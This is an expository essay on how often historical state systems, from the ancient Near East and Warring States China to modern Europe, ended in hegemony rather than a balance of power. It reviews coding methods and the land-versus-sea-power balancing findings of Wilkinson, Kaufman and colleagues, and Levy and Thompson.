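# How often historical state systems ended in hegemony rather than a balance of power

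## State systems, hegemony and the claim that balance is normal

For much of recorded history, the states of a region have had no government above them, and from time to time one has grown strong enough to threaten the independence of the rest. The others sometimes stopped it, but in other cases it came to rule or direct them all. Scholars of international relations have long argued about which outcome is usual. In Europe after 1495, the Habsburg rulers Charles V and Philip II, then Louis XIV and Napoleon of France, and then Germany in two world wars all made bids for hegemony, meaning sustained attempts to dominate the whole system, but none achieved lasting dominance. In China, by contrast, a group of states fought and bargained with one another for more than four centuries until one of them, Qin, conquered the last of the others in 221 BCE.

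The contrast is hard to explain because the two systems had so much in common. Hui's *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* compares Europe from 1495 to 1815 with China from 656 to 221 BCE and finds that both had frequent war, decaying feudal ties, emerging sovereign territorial states and, for a time, a balance of power. Those features alone therefore cannot be what kept Europe divided. Some people who study AI are interested in this record because they think advanced AI could give one state a large enough lead to dominate the others, and they want to know whether the others would be likely to stop it from doing so.

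### Systems, hegemony and empire

A state system is a group of states that must each take the others' behaviour into account when deciding how to act. *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) takes this definition from Hedley Bull and Adam Watson. Contact alone does not make a system. Rome and Han China traded through intermediaries, but neither had to plan its wars around the other's army. The members don't all have to be states in the modern sense. Kaufman and his co-editors count any body that acted on its own in dealings with the others, especially if it controlled armed force, so a tribe or a city can qualify.

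Political scientists call a system anarchic when no authority stands above its members, whether or not it is orderly. Watson, a British diplomat and historian, placed anarchy at one end of a scale that runs through hegemony, suzerainty and dominion to empire. A hegemon steers what other states do abroad and leaves their domestic affairs largely alone. A suzerain is an overlord whose superior standing other rulers formally acknowledge, as the rulers of Korea and Vietnam did with Ming China. In a dominion, the stronger state also shapes the internal government of communities that remain separate. An empire rules formerly independent states directly. Real systems usually sit at several points on the scale at once, since a state may govern one neighbour, direct the diplomacy of a second and bargain with a third.

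Kaufman and colleagues follow the political scientist Michael Doyle, who defined hegemony as effective control by one state over the foreign policy of another. This definition lets historians ask how much of the system a state controlled, whereas the older one, controlling leadership of the international system as a whole, allows only a yes or no. The editors add a rule of thumb that a system is primarily hierarchic when one state dominates most of it politically and militarily. Without some such rule, even Rome would not qualify, because it never controlled Parthia or the larger German tribes. Historians must still judge what "most" means and where the edges of the system lay.

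A balance is a distribution of power with two or more leading states, none of them able to dominate the rest. Polarity is the number of leading powers: one in a unipolar system, two in a bipolar one, several in a multipolar one. Polarity measures capabilities, while Doyle's hegemony measures control, so a system can be unipolar without being fully hegemonic. Such a system is not a balance either, because it has only one leading power. The world after the Soviet collapse was an example. Most scholars described it as unipolar, but in 1999 the French foreign minister, Hubert Védrine, said that the whole of French foreign policy aimed at a world of several poles, which suggests that Washington did not control that policy.

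In 1953, Ernst Haas found eight meanings of the phrase "balance of power", some of which contradict each other. The United States government said in its 2002 security strategy that it sought a balance of power favouring human freedom. It was describing American predominance, which is nearly the opposite of what most American scholars mean by the term.

### What balance-of-power theory claims

The best-known modern version is in Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979). Waltz assumed that states want to survive and that, under anarchy, no higher authority protects them. Each state must therefore rely on its own strength, and when a neighbour grows much stronger, it arms or finds allies to protect its independence. If enough states do this, power returns to something like a balance, whether or not any of them wanted one for its own sake. Waltz thought this pattern held wherever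 states compete freely and, as Hui points out, named China in the Warring States era as an example, though Qin eventually conquered the other states in that system.

In a 2004 review of the literature, Jack Levy stated the core of the theory more strictly, as the claim that hegemonies do not form in systems of many states because the other leading states balance against the threat of one. In an earlier essay, which Hui quotes, Levy wrote that balancing can prevent hegemony in two ways: ambitious states hold back because they foresee a hostile coalition, or they press on and a coalition defeats them.

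Waltz's wording is looser than Levy's, which makes his claim harder to test. Waltz wrote that a balance, once disrupted, "will be restored in one way or another". A hegemony that lasted two centuries would contradict Levy's claim but not clearly Waltz's, because Waltz set no date for the restoration. Every empire has so far ended, so a defender of Waltz can always treat the eventual collapse as the restoration he predicted. Levy's version is also difficult to test in some cases. If the prospect of a coalition deters a state, no coalition appears, and historians have to infer from its absence whether fear of one made the difference.

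Scholars also disagree about where the theory applies. Waltz meant it for all state systems, while others confine it to states that share a landmass. Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, find frequent balancing against would-be hegemons in Europe and much less against the leading sea power. They attribute the difference to sea powers wanting markets more than other great powers' territory. Another dispute is about what states react to. Stephen Walt argued in 1987 that they balance against whichever state threatens them most, which need not be the strongest. Kaufman and colleagues set Walt's version aside when studying hegemony, arguing that an alliance against a threatening neighbour does nothing to keep the system balanced if a different state is the real contender for hegemony.

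### Four states and their choices

Suppose four states have different strengths: Arden has 40, Brill 25, Corva 20 and Dunmore 15. Arden wants to dominate the others. Brill borders Arden, Corva lies behind Brill, and Dunmore is far away across a strait.

If Brill and Corva form an alliance, which is called external balancing, they can field 45 against Arden's 40. If Brill instead raises taxes and builds a larger army, it is balancing internally. One way to do that is emulation, which means copying the methods that made Arden strong. Corva may reason that Brill will have to fight in any case and leave it to fight alone, with 25 against Arden's 40. This is buck-passing. Dunmore may go further and join Arden, out of fear or in return for one of Corva's ports. This is bandwagoning, and it is worse for the others than neutrality. All three together would have outweighed Arden by 60 to 40, but with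 Dunmore's help Arden outweighs Brill and Corva by 55 to 45.

Kaufman and colleagues would class Dunmore's alliance with Arden as bandwagoning even if Dunmore joined only because of an old quarrel with Corva, and even if its ministers call the alliance a balance against Corva. They reserve "balancing" for action aimed at checking the potential hegemon of the whole system.

Theorists who expect balancing think Brill will resist first, because it is the most likely first victim and can fight from its own fortresses, which is cheaper than sending an army abroad. They also expect more resistance from strong states than from weak ones, since a strong state's choice can change the result. Sceptics reply with the theory of collective action, which the economist Mancur Olson set out in 1965. Arden's defeat would benefit all three of its rivals, including any that did no fighting, so each has a reason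 to leave the fighting to the others. Also, nobody knows for sure at the start that Arden is the danger, and Corva may have spent the last thirty years worrying about Brill.

### Behaviour and outcome

Balance-of-power theory combines a claim about behaviour, that states balance against a potential hegemon, with a claim about outcomes, that hegemonies do not form or do not last. Either claim can be true even if the other is false.

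Suppose Brill, Corva and Dunmore ally against Arden in time but march separately, and Arden defeats them one by one. The states behaved as the theory says, yet the system ended in hegemony. Now suppose that Corva and Dunmore do nothing, while Brill fortifies its mountain passes and Arden exhausts its treasury trying to get through them. Two of the three threatened states never balanced, yet no hegemony formed. Arden might also conquer Brill and then find that the garrisons cost more than the province pays in tax, in which case the limit on its growth has nothing to do with alliances. A researcher who counts alliances would treat the defeated coalition as evidence for the theory and Brill's lone defense as evidence against it. A researcher who looks only at how systems end would reach the opposite conclusion in each case.

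Fiammenghi uses a similar example in *The Security Curve and the Structure of International Politics*, where one state resists a rising power and three others stand aside. Many scholars would say that balancing had not occurred, because most states did not take part. Others would say that it had worked, provided the one state's effort was enough to restore a rough equality. Fiammenghi traces the confusion to Waltz, who defends both readings in his book. Waltz argues in one chapter that balance can result even if no state intends it, and in another that competition presses states to behave alike.

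The ambiguity makes the theory harder to refute. According to Kaufman and colleagues, most scholars accept that the European outcome was roughly balanced but doubt that balancing brought it about. In the ancient cases, hegemony is the outcome "over and over again", and the editors say that judging by outcomes alone would immediately refute the theory. They therefore also examine behaviour, to see whether states tried to balance and were overwhelmed. This is generous to the theory, and it is also more useful for anyone who wants to know why resistance failed. But if the theory holds only as an account of what states attempt, it no longer offers the reassurance that their attempts will prevent hegemony. Levy and Thompson (2002), in *Hegemonic Threats and Great Power Balancing in Europe, 1494/5-2000*, complained that researchers had rarely if ever systematically tested even the claim about behaviour.

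### The opposite expectation

Robert Gilpin, a realist like Waltz, also started from anarchy but expected it to produce empires. In *War and Change in World Politics* (1981), he analysed expansion in terms of costs and benefits, and thought the benefits would usually be larger at first. Land was the source of both wealth and soldiers in farming societies, so a bigger state was stronger, other things being equal. It could spread the cost of defence over more subjects and abolish the tolls its neighbours had charged on trade. Better transport and weapons also reduced the rate at which a state's power falls with distance from home (the "loss-of-strength gradient"). Gilpin concluded that the recurrent pattern in every known civilisation was "for one state to unify the system under its imperial domination".

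Gilpin did not think such growth could go on for ever. Past some point, each new province costs more to take and hold than it returns. Hui treats Gilpin as the best exponent of this second check on conquest, alongside the balance of power. Gilpin's disagreement with Waltz is therefore partly about timing. Both accept, for example, that rivals copy a leading state's methods, but Waltz's theory requires the copying to happen soon enough to prevent a hegemony, whereas Gilpin thought it wore a hegemony down after it had formed.

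Watson reached a similar expectation by different reasoning. He belonged to the English School, a group of scholars who study states as members of a society with shared rules and beliefs, and his 1992 survey of state systems found some degree of hierarchy to be typical. Large inequalities in population and resources were part of the explanation, and so were ideas. Rulers who regard a single overlord as the proper order may accept one without being beaten first, and on this view Europe's balance lasted partly because Europeans approved of balances. This claim is harder to test than Gilpin's because rulers who have lost a war also tend to approve of the winner afterwards, which makes it difficult to tell whether approval led them to accept an overlord or followed from defeat.

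In Fiammenghi's account, both expectations can hold because other states' response depends on how strong the leading state already is. Growth at first makes a state safer, since it attracts allies and deters rivals. Past a first threshold, further growth frightens the allies away and brings the rivals together. Past a second, no possible coalition can win, so the other states accommodate the leader. In the invented case, Arden at 40 has to fear a coalition of 60. If it had absorbed enough of Brill to reach 55, the remaining 45 could not match it even if they were fully united. The argument assumes that internal balancing achieves relatively little, so the others cannot regain parity by building up their own strength. Where they can reform and rearm quickly, the second threshold is higher.

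Hui argues that neither domination nor balance is the default, and that domination is "no less possible than the balance of power". A state seeking domination can split the coalitions against it, use bribery, deceit and brutality, and reform its own administration so that conquest pays for itself. Its targets can also ally and reform. Which side prevails depends on choices and circumstances as well as the structure of the system.

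The ancient evidence shows that balance is not a universal law, at least in Levy's strict form. Kaufman and colleagues looked outside modern Europe because scholars had built the theory from European history and could not use the same history to confirm that it applied elsewhere. But their eight case studies include Assyria, Rome and Qin, which are famous in large part because they won, and a selection like this cannot show how often balance fails.

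## How historical systems are counted as balanced or hegemonic

To work out how often balance fails, researchers need a record of the uneventful centuries as well as the famous conquests. They build one by coding, which means reading historians' narratives and deciding, for example, that one power dominated the Near East in 850 BCE and that none did in 800. The political scientist David Wilkinson has coded several ancient systems. His study of the Near East, *The Power Configuration Sequence of the Central World System, 1500–700 BC* (2004), covers eight centuries in which Egypt, Assyria and the Hittite kingdom of Hatti, in Anatolia, each seemed at times about to take over the whole system. He published his narrative along with his labels so that readers can check and dispute each judgement.

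### From a narrative to a label

A researcher coding a historical system first decides which states belong to it. Wilkinson groups states that make war and alliances with one another. By that test, the Egyptian and Mesopotamian networks merged about 1500 BCE, so he starts at that date. He excludes Greece, which he assigns to a separate Aegean system, and Punt, on the coast of present-day Eritrea and Somalia, which traded with Egypt but apparently had no military or political dealings with it. Motin (2024), in *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd*, uses a similar test, asking whether every member could take part in one general war. By his reading, the world had several separate systems until 1860, when the end of the Second Opium War joined East Asia to the system centred on Europe.

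Researchers must next decide which actors to count as members of the system, which can be hard even for recent decades. Kaufman and colleagues ask whether Hezbollah after 1990 was an independent actor, a part of the Lebanese state or a tool of Syrian or Iranian policy. Wilkinson counts Egypt as one great power in 950 BCE and three in 810 BCE, because rival dynasties had divided the country. A civil war can therefore raise the number of great powers without making any of them stronger.

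The coder must then judge which states controlled others, and in the ancient Near East submission could be brief. The Phoenician city of Byblos paid tribute to Ashurnasirpal II of Assyria sometime between 877 and 867 BCE, yet in 853 it sent men to fight his successor, Shalmaneser III, at Qarqar in Syria. It is hard to say whether Assyria controlled the city's foreign policy in the years between. Wilkinson codes hegemony only if the other states, especially former great powers, acknowledge one state's supremacy and behave accordingly, by paying tribute or following its lead. If one state's sphere of influence outgrows all others but many states still resist or ignore its claims, he codes unipolarity, which is the furthest Assyria got on his scale.

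A system's polarity depends on what qualifies a state as a great power. Motin uses John Mearsheimer's test, under which a great power must be able to put up a serious fight in an all-out conventional war against the strongest state. He sets aside Wilkinson's codings because they rest on which states appear in the histories. The disagreement doesn't always change whether a system counts as a balance. For 920 to 900 BCE, Wilkinson lists Egypt, Assyria and the Phoenician trading state of Tyre and Sidon. Motin regards land forces as the ultimate form of military power and would probably exclude the Phoenicians, but the two remaining great powers would still form a balance. If Egypt also failed his test, Assyria would be the only great power.

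Scholars also disagree about how many great powers exist today, even though they have data on budgets and troop numbers. Motin counts three (the United States, China and Russia) and cites colleagues who count two or only one. Labels for systems in the eleventh century BCE are unlikely to be more certain.

### The Near East from 1500 to 700 BCE

Wilkinson assigned a label to every tenth year, 81 labels in all. Each label describes only that year but counts as a decade in the totals.

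| Configuration | Meaning | Readings | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empire | One centralised state controls the vast majority of territory and people | 0 | 0% |
| Hegemony | One state leads others that keep their internal autonomy | 3 | 3.7% |
| Unipolarity | One great power, whose claims many states resist or ignore | 21 | 25.9% |
| Bipolarity | Two great powers | 6 | 7.4% |
| Tripolarity | Three great powers | 15 | 18.5% |
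| Multipolarity | More than three great powers | 36 | 44.4% |
| Nonpolarity | Many small states and no great power | 0 | 0% |

There were two or more great powers at 57 of the 81 dates, or 70%, so balance was the usual condition. A single power stood above the rest at the other 24. Only three of those dates, for Egypt between 1380 and 1360 BCE, meet Wilkinson's test for hegemony, and none meets his test for empire. By the same table, then, one state dominated 30% of the time if unipolarity counts as domination, 4% if only hegemony or empire counts, and never if only empire does. Kaufman and colleagues group unipolar systems with hegemonic ones as the opposite of balance, which gives 30%. Levy's strict claim that hegemonies do not form at all is wrong even if only the 4% count.

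Wilkinson asked a narrower question, whether multipolarity was the norm. He distinguished a strong version of that claim, that most readings are multipolar, from a weak version, that multipolarity is the most common label. The Near East meets only the weak standard, with 44% of its readings multipolar. It would have met both if he had also counted systems with two or three great powers as balances.

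The percentages are also much less certain than they would be if the 81 decade-by-decade readings were independent. The label changed only 25 times, so the record consists of 26 separate spells. One of them, the multipolar spell from 1050 to 930 BCE, supplies 13 of the 36 multipolar readings.

Wilkinson then looked at how the system moved between labels, and this evidence is much worse for balance-of-power theory. A single power rose out of a multipolar system seven times. The first two times, both involving Egypt, other states mainly responded by bandwagoning. The next four times, the threatened states fought separately and lost, a pattern Wilkinson calls "isolationist neutralism". A coalition formed in time only in the seventh case, against Sargon II of Assyria after 720 BCE, and it also lost.

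Coalitions were no better at bringing down a dominant power. The system returned from one dominant power to multipolarity six times: twice when Egypt turned inward under kings more interested in affairs at home, once when rebellion ended Hatti's lead, and three times when civil war ended Assyria's. During the long multipolar periods, most states showed no ambition to dominate the system and were busy with local wars or internal disputes. Wilkinson found only one balancing coalition in all those years, and it failed. These periods count as balance in the totals, but they provide little evidence of whether states would resist a bid for hegemony, because few states made one.

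Wilkinson's own narrative gives reason to question some of these classifications. He classes the response to Tiglath-pileser III of Assyria in the 740s as isolated resistance, but he also says that Tiglath-pileser defeated Urartu, a kingdom around Lake Van, and its Syrian ally Arpad in 743. Two allied states fighting one rising power look like at least a small coalition. He counts the league that fought Shalmaneser III at Qarqar in 853 as a failure because Assyria remained the only great power. But the league, led by the king of Damascus, fought again in 849, 848 and 845, and Wilkinson says Israel and Tyre paid Shalmaneser tribute only after it had broken up. The league did not restore a balance, but it may well have delayed Assyrian control of southern Syria by a decade.

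Dates and sources add further error. Sargon II seized the Assyrian throne in the late 720s, Babylon revolted at once, and the reading for 720 lists ten great powers. The readings for 730 and 710 list only Assyria. Readings taken every ten years show only roughly how long that interruption lasted. Wilkinson thinks the approximation is probably good but admits that some changes happened between readings. He also had to choose among at least nine chronologies for Egypt and decide what gaps in the records meant. He took short gaps to be periods when a state concentrated on its internal affairs, and the 300-year gap in the records of Elam, in south-western Iran, to be a collapse. The surviving records are fullest where boastful conquerors wrote them, which may make the conquerors look more dominant than they were.

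### Years, bids and endings

Hui's dates for China show how much the result depends on what the researcher counts. Her system runs for 435 years, from 656 BCE to Qin's final conquest in 221 BCE. If one dates Qin's dominance to 257 BCE, no state dominated for 399 of those years, or 92%, which is a better record for balance than the Near East's. Dating Qin's dominance fifty years earlier would only reduce the share to 80%.

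But the Chinese system ended in empire, so a list of systems sorted by how they ended shows it as a case in which balance failed and leaves out the four centuries of independence before the conquest. Counting bids for hegemony instead gives six failures and one success.

These figures can all be correct because they measure different things. The share of years measures how much of the time a system was balanced or hegemonic. The share of bids measures how often challengers succeeded, and the ending records whether the member states finally kept their independence. The figures diverge so sharply because a system that survives a failed bid may face another, whereas a successful bid can eliminate the states that would have resisted the next one. A system that faces enough challengers can therefore end in conquest even if nearly all of them failed.

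Bids for hegemony are probably the most natural unit for asking whether resistance works, but they are also the hardest to list. Between 1460 and 1450 BCE, Thutmose III of Egypt defeated a defensive coalition at Megiddo but could not secure Syria, where individual states went on resisting. Wilkinson codes the system as multipolar both before the battle and in 1450, so the attempt does not appear in his labels. By 1440 Egypt was the sole great power. A coder could count this as a failed bid followed by a successful one, or as a single bid that took twenty years. Egypt's three separate spells of predominance before 1340 could likewise be three bids or one bid with interruptions. A list of bids also leaves out any that were never made for fear of a coalition.

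A simpler weakness of counting by endings is that the result can depend on the end date chosen. Wilkinson calls his stopping point of 700 BCE arbitrary. Assyria was then the only great power, so his system ends unbalanced. If he had stopped in 720 BCE, it would have ended with ten great powers.

### The comparison of eight cases

Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007), in *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*, published an article-length version of the best-known comparison of premodern systems. Its nine authors also wrote the chapters of the volume that Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth edited, which grew out of a workshop at Dartmouth College in October 2003. The volume's case studies are:

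- Assyria and the Middle East, 900–600 BCE
- the Greek cities and Persia in the fifth century BCE
- Greek politics and the rise of Rome, around 200 BCE
- northern India, about 600–232 BCE
- the ancient Chinese system
- Rome's constitution and the growth of its empire
- the state systems of the Americas, 1400–1800 CE
- East Asia, 1300–1900 CE

The eight chapters are not eight independent cases, because two deal with Rome and two with the Greeks. The editors count seven systems.

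The contributors tested the prediction of balance against Gilpin and Watson's prediction of hierarchy, examining behaviour as well as outcomes. They also considered the predictions that, once a state has pulled far ahead, resistance to an established hegemon should grow as it weakens and imperial expansion should bring new opponents into the system.

The editors concluded that much conventional wisdom about the balance of power "does not survive contact with non-European evidence". Hegemony was the recurring outcome. They found no consistent effect of geography. The Aegean and the Hellespont helped to keep Persia out of Greece, for instance, but the Romans later used the whole Mediterranean as a line of communication. Economic motives also seemed to explain little about when empires grew, because resources were always worth taking, while conquerors' ability to take them varied.

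To measure how often balance failed, Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007) used a larger database, which they describe as covering the majority of known international history. In *Conclusion*, the last chapter of their edited volume, they count how many decades systems spent in each polarity. The volume's introduction describes this test but gives none of the figures, and the chapter is not free to read. Like Wilkinson's method, this one counts time, so it has the same strengths and weaknesses. It gives quiet decades the same weight as contested ones, and a single long spell can make up much of the total.

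### Three objections to the counts

Wilkinson's codings give a rough idea of how much it would matter if the editors had chosen their eight cases for their outcomes. The volume's Assyrian chapter begins in 900 BCE. From then until 700 BCE, where his codings stop, one power stood alone at 10 of 21 dates, or nearly half, compared with 30% for his whole period. No power stood alone at any of the 15 dates from 1050 to 910 BCE. A historian who starts when Assyria begins to expand will therefore find domination much more often than one who starts 150 years earlier.

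The editors reply that they were testing a claim about all systems. Waltz wrote in 1993 that hegemony leads to balance and has done so "through all of the centuries we can contemplate". A few clear exceptions are enough to refute this claim, however the researcher found them, at least if they lasted long enough to count as hegemony. They do not refute the weaker claim that balance is usual, which can only be tested with a count that includes the unremarkable periods.

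A second objection is that scholars can draw a system's boundary to suit their argument. Almost every empire had some independent power beyond its frontier, and whether the system looks balanced or ruled by one state may depend on whether that power is counted. The problem is inherent because systems do grow. As an empire annexes its borderlands, the tribes beyond them come under pressure and may form their own states, and the other states begin to take distant kingdoms into account. Wilkinson, for example, added Kush, in Nubia, to his list of great powers for 770 BCE and Phrygia, in Anatolia, for 720 BCE.

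The editors' rule of thumb, that one state need only dominate most of a system, removes the worst abuses but leaves difficult cases where two systems merge. The volume's East Asian chapter runs to 1900, while Motin thinks that East Asia stopped being a separate system in 1860. If he is right, China's standing among its neighbours between 1860 and 1900 was a regional matter within a worldwide system, and any hierarchy that remained there could not count as systemic.

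The third objection is that the studies count regional hegemony as hegemony over a whole system. The editors treat ancient systems as confined to one region, which fits their definition of a system as long as the region's states did not have to take any outside power into account. But this means Qin's conquest in the third century BCE counts as systemic, even though an equally large conquest today could leave several great powers elsewhere untouched.

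The editors point out that most of their systems were geographically contiguous most of the time, so their evidence bears on both Waltz's universal version of the theory and the version limited to states that share a landmass. For the same reason, the evidence cannot show how a system divided by oceans would behave.

The opposite mistake is also possible, because evenly matched powers may each dominate the smaller states around them. Wilkinson codes a system as bipolar when two states have spheres of influence of similar size, as Egypt and Mitanni, a kingdom in northern Mesopotamia, did in 1420 and 1410 BCE. Both dates count as evidence of balance, although a small city inside either sphere may have had no foreign policy of its own. Doyle defines hegemony by how many states a power controls, so his definition would allow for two hegemonies in one system, which a single label for the whole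 system cannot show.

### Strong and weak versions of the theory

Nexon (2009), in *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, reviewed four books on the subject and concluded that they gave strong reasons to reject the idea that balance is the normal condition of international politics. He proposed distinguishing balance-of-power theory from theories of power balances, which concern outcomes, and theories of balancing, which concern behaviour.

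In a blog post on the review, *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (2009), Nexon wrote that the theory's stronger variants "cannot survive the combined weight of arguments and evidence" in the four books. He thought there was a case for keeping a weak variant, which retains Waltz's account of the pressures that anarchy puts on states but drops his prediction about where those pressures lead. The problem, for Nexon, is that hardly anybody disagrees with this variant. Theorists of hegemony such as Gilpin also believe that anarchy makes states care about relative power. If the theory no longer predicts a balance, it is not clear how it differs from its rivals.

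In another post, *Realism and the Great Balance of Power Debate*, Nexon argued that Russia and China had done some balancing, and that most balancing does not resemble the naval race between Britain and Germany. He thought the theory's problems lay largely "elsewhere in time and space". How much balancing researchers find will depend partly on whether they count only formal alliances and arms races.

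The weak version of the theory, which predicts that states will resist a potential hegemon but not that they will succeed, fits a history in which states resisted and were overwhelmed. Kaufman and colleagues looked for this pattern in their cases. Wilkinson's Near East shows nearly the reverse. There were usually several great powers, roughly as the theory's prediction about outcomes requires, but states rarely resisted together, often did so late, and never did enough to restore multipolarity. This record therefore supports the prediction about behaviour, which the weak version keeps, less than the prediction about outcomes, which it drops.

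Wilkinson considered several other reasons why multipolarity kept returning. Conquerors may have taken on more commitments than they could sustain, or relied too much on personal loyalty and tribute, where later empires governed through officials. He also noticed that coalitions against Assyria formed more readily towards the end of the period he studied. Rulers may have been learning to balance, which would mean that the theory describes an acquired habit. He suggested that testing this idea would require extending the codings past 700 BCE.

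## How often European great powers allied against the strongest state

If balancing is a habit that rulers acquire, it should be easiest to find in modern Europe, where governments wrote the balance of power into treaties and claimed to fight wars for it. The political scientists Jack Levy and William Thompson studied how often the European great powers formed balancing coalitions. Because "balance of power" has many meanings, they first had to choose a claim to test. In a 2002 conference paper, they argued that nearly all the theory's supporters and critics would accept one proposition as a fair statement of it. The paper was about hegemonic threats, so the test was whether great powers combine against a state that might dominate Europe. They published the finished study, which covers 1495 to 1999, in 2005.

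### Strong leaders and weaker ones

*Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing* (Levy and Thompson 2007) reports that the great powers systematically balanced against land powers that approached hegemony in Europe, but not against weaker leading land powers.

Some state always has the strongest army, so a theory that predicted a coalition against every leader would be wrong much of the time. After 1871, for example, Germany probably had the best army in Europe, yet Austria-Hungary, Italy and Russia all signed agreements with it in the 1870s and 1880s. France and Russia allied against it only in the 1890s, after Germany had let its treaty with Russia lapse.

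An average over all leaders would hide this difference. As an invented example, suppose a researcher divides a system's history into 100 equal periods. The leader is close to hegemony in 20 of them, and the other states form a coalition in 16 of those. The leader is weaker in the other 80, and the other states form a coalition in 8 of those. Coalitions appear in only 24% of all periods, which makes balancing look uncommon, but the rate is 80% when the leader is close to hegemony and 10% when it is not. Levy's strict version of the theory concerns only the first rate.

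The pattern also fits the first threshold in Fiammenghi's account, the point at which further growth starts to frighten the strongest state's friends. The pattern implies that European states usually waited to combine against the strongest state until it looked able to control the others. Waiting saves money if most leading states never reach that point, but it leaves less time to organise against one that does.

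Two problems make it harder to infer cause from this pattern. A state facing a hostile coalition raises more troops, so if strength is measured by army size, the state may look unusually strong partly because a coalition has already formed against it. The coalition's members also arm, which reduces this effect but may not eliminate it. There were also only a handful of separate bids for hegemony in five centuries, and the coalitions against Louis XIV, for example, involved many of the same governments each time. Several coalitions against one king are weaker evidence of a general rule than the same number against unrelated challengers.

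A count of coalitions also misses internal balancing, such as the battleships that Germany built before 1914 to challenge Britain's lead at sea.

### Why armies cause more alarm than fleets

At sea, strength had the opposite effect. Levy and Thompson found in a 2010 study that other great powers formed fewer and smaller coalitions against the leading sea power when it held a larger share of the world's naval strength. Great powers also allied with the sea leader more often than against it, and in larger groups.

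In *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, Levy and Thompson argue that governments most want to protect their territory and constitutional order. A large army can invade a country, occupy its land, take its resources, depose its rulers and impose a different social system. A state with a large fleet and a small army can do much less of this to another great power, and usually has less reason to try, because it builds its navy mainly to protect and expand trade. Other governments may resent its control of distant markets or the terms on which it trades, but they fear invasion more. Levy and Thompson quote the British writer Norman Angell, who asked in 1915 why the world feared German militarism but not British "marinism", and answered that only militarism encroached on political and social freedom.

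The leading sea power is usually also the leading economy. The Netherlands held that position in the seventeenth century, Britain in the eighteenth and nineteenth, and the United States holds it now, with air and space power as well as a fleet. Such a state can offer other great powers trade and the rules that support it. Levy and Thompson argue that great powers may side with it to get help against a threatening land power or an old rival, to gain economically, or to share the spoils of a war it is likely to win.

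They expect sea powers to be a greater threat to one another than to the leading land powers, because trading states compete for the same routes and markets. England and the Dutch Republic fought three naval wars between 1652 and 1674. In the last, England fought its commercial rival in alliance with Louis XIV, whose army was a far greater danger to the Dutch than the English fleet was.

Dominance at sea is not hegemony in Doyle's sense. In 1860, Britain could dominate the oceans without deciding what France or Russia did on land. Because the other great powers kept their independence, the absence of a coalition against Britain is consistent with Levy's strict claim. It does contradict the popular belief that states always ally against the strongest one.

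### How much the difference between land and sea explains

Other great powers sometimes fought the leading sea power together. France and Spain both entered the American War of Independence against Britain, and the Dutch were also at war with Britain by the end of 1780. Levy and Thompson claim only that such coalitions were much less common than coalitions against land powers, so one case does not refute them, but it does show that governments sometimes considered British sea power reason enough for a major war.

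Alliances with sea leaders are harder to interpret because the same treaty can be evidence for both halves of the argument. When Austria joined Britain against France, it allied with the leading sea power and balanced against the leading land power. Austria's choice showed that it feared France more than Britain, but not how it would have treated Britain if France had been weak. Much of the support Britain attracted may have depended on there being a more frightening state on the continent.

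Fear, as well as trust, could explain why coalitions against stronger sea leaders were smaller. A navy that can keep rival fleets in port might soon pass Fiammenghi's second threshold, beyond which no coalition can win, because a coalition has to bring its ships together before they can fight as one. Resistance would then have looked hopeless, whereas Levy and Thompson think it looked unnecessary. Their third motive, a share of the spoils, is a form of bandwagoning and does not require anyone to think the leader harmless.

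Levy and Thompson mostly describe how sea powers treat other great powers, but weaker peoples had a different experience. Britain's East India Company arrived in India by sea and then conquered much of the country with an army, so Indian rulers faced the same kind of territorial threat that a land power poses. Island states can also conquer territory on the mainland, as Japan did when it seized Manchuria in 1931 and invaded the rest of China in 1937. If a sea leader began raising a large army, its neighbours would have the same reasons to ally against it as against any land power.

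Gartzke and Lindsay (2020) give another reason to doubt that fleets are harmless. They found that navies help leaders intervene in distant places where their interests are more peripheral. The same mobility lets leaders reconsider a commitment when the risk outgrows the interest. A sea power may therefore be more likely to interfere and less reliable as an ally, and Gartzke and Lindsay suggest that offshore balancing, in which a state across the water intervenes to stop any one power from dominating a continent, may be destabilising. A threatened state may thus have less reason to trust a sea power to stay in the fight. These findings do not show that sea powers threaten conquest, however, which is the threat on which Levy and Thompson's argument rests.

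A comparison of armies and fleets can also miss a longer-term danger, an economic lead that can widen for decades without any single act that would bring a coalition together. *By Land or by Sea* (2025), an essay by a historian at the US Naval War College, argues that the Industrial Revolution increased the advantage of maritime powers because trade and industry became a much easier source of power than war. Both world wars devastated much of Europe and left the American economy unharmed.

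The disagreement matters most for the United States after the Cold War. Many scholars were puzzled that no coalition formed against a state with an unprecedented lead. Levy and Thompson reply that there is no puzzle, because the theory never applied to the leading sea power. The political scientist Christopher Layne predicted in the early 1990s that new great powers would soon emerge as counterweights. He later admitted he had been wrong, but he stood by his reasoning and suggested that China's rise might gradually be fulfilling the prediction.

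If Layne is right, resistance to the United States was only delayed and should grow as rivals gain the means to resist. If Levy and Thompson are right, resistance should depend more on whether the United States threatens other great powers' territory. China's growth alone doesn't show which explanation is right, since a country may get richer and arm for reasons that have little to do with restoring a balance of power.

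### Whether the condition saves the theory

Levy and Thompson think the main predictions of balance-of-power theory hold for Europe, and possibly for other "autonomous continental systems", but do not extend to the worldwide competition between sea powers. A continental system is one whose main members can reach each other by land. It is autonomous if those members, rather than outside powers, decide what happens in it.

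This condition accounts for the American case and for Britain in the nineteenth century, but it explains much less about the ancient hegemonies. Qin and its victims shared a landmass, as did the kingdoms of northern India, and Assyria expanded mainly by marching its army into neighbouring states. These conquerors could occupy land and remove its rulers, which is the threat that Levy and Thompson think provokes a coalition. Yet in Wilkinson's Near Eastern cases, a coalition formed in time against only one of seven rising powers. If armies on the border cause balancing, such coalitions should have been much more common.

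A defender would find it hard to argue that the Near Eastern or Chinese system was not autonomous. Under Wilkinson's boundary, no outside power could decide events in the Near East, and China's conqueror was a member of the Chinese system.

The other way to defend balance-of-power theory is to add more conditions. In their 2007 paper, Levy and Thompson argued that the European and global systems of the last five centuries had a distinctive set of arrangements that are "probably not generalizable to other systems". If balancing depended on circumstances peculiar to modern Europe, Qin's victory in ancient China is no objection to the theory. But the theory then gives little reason to expect balancing anywhere else, even on land. It can guide expectations about another system only to the extent that somebody can identify which circumstances mattered and show that the other system shares them.

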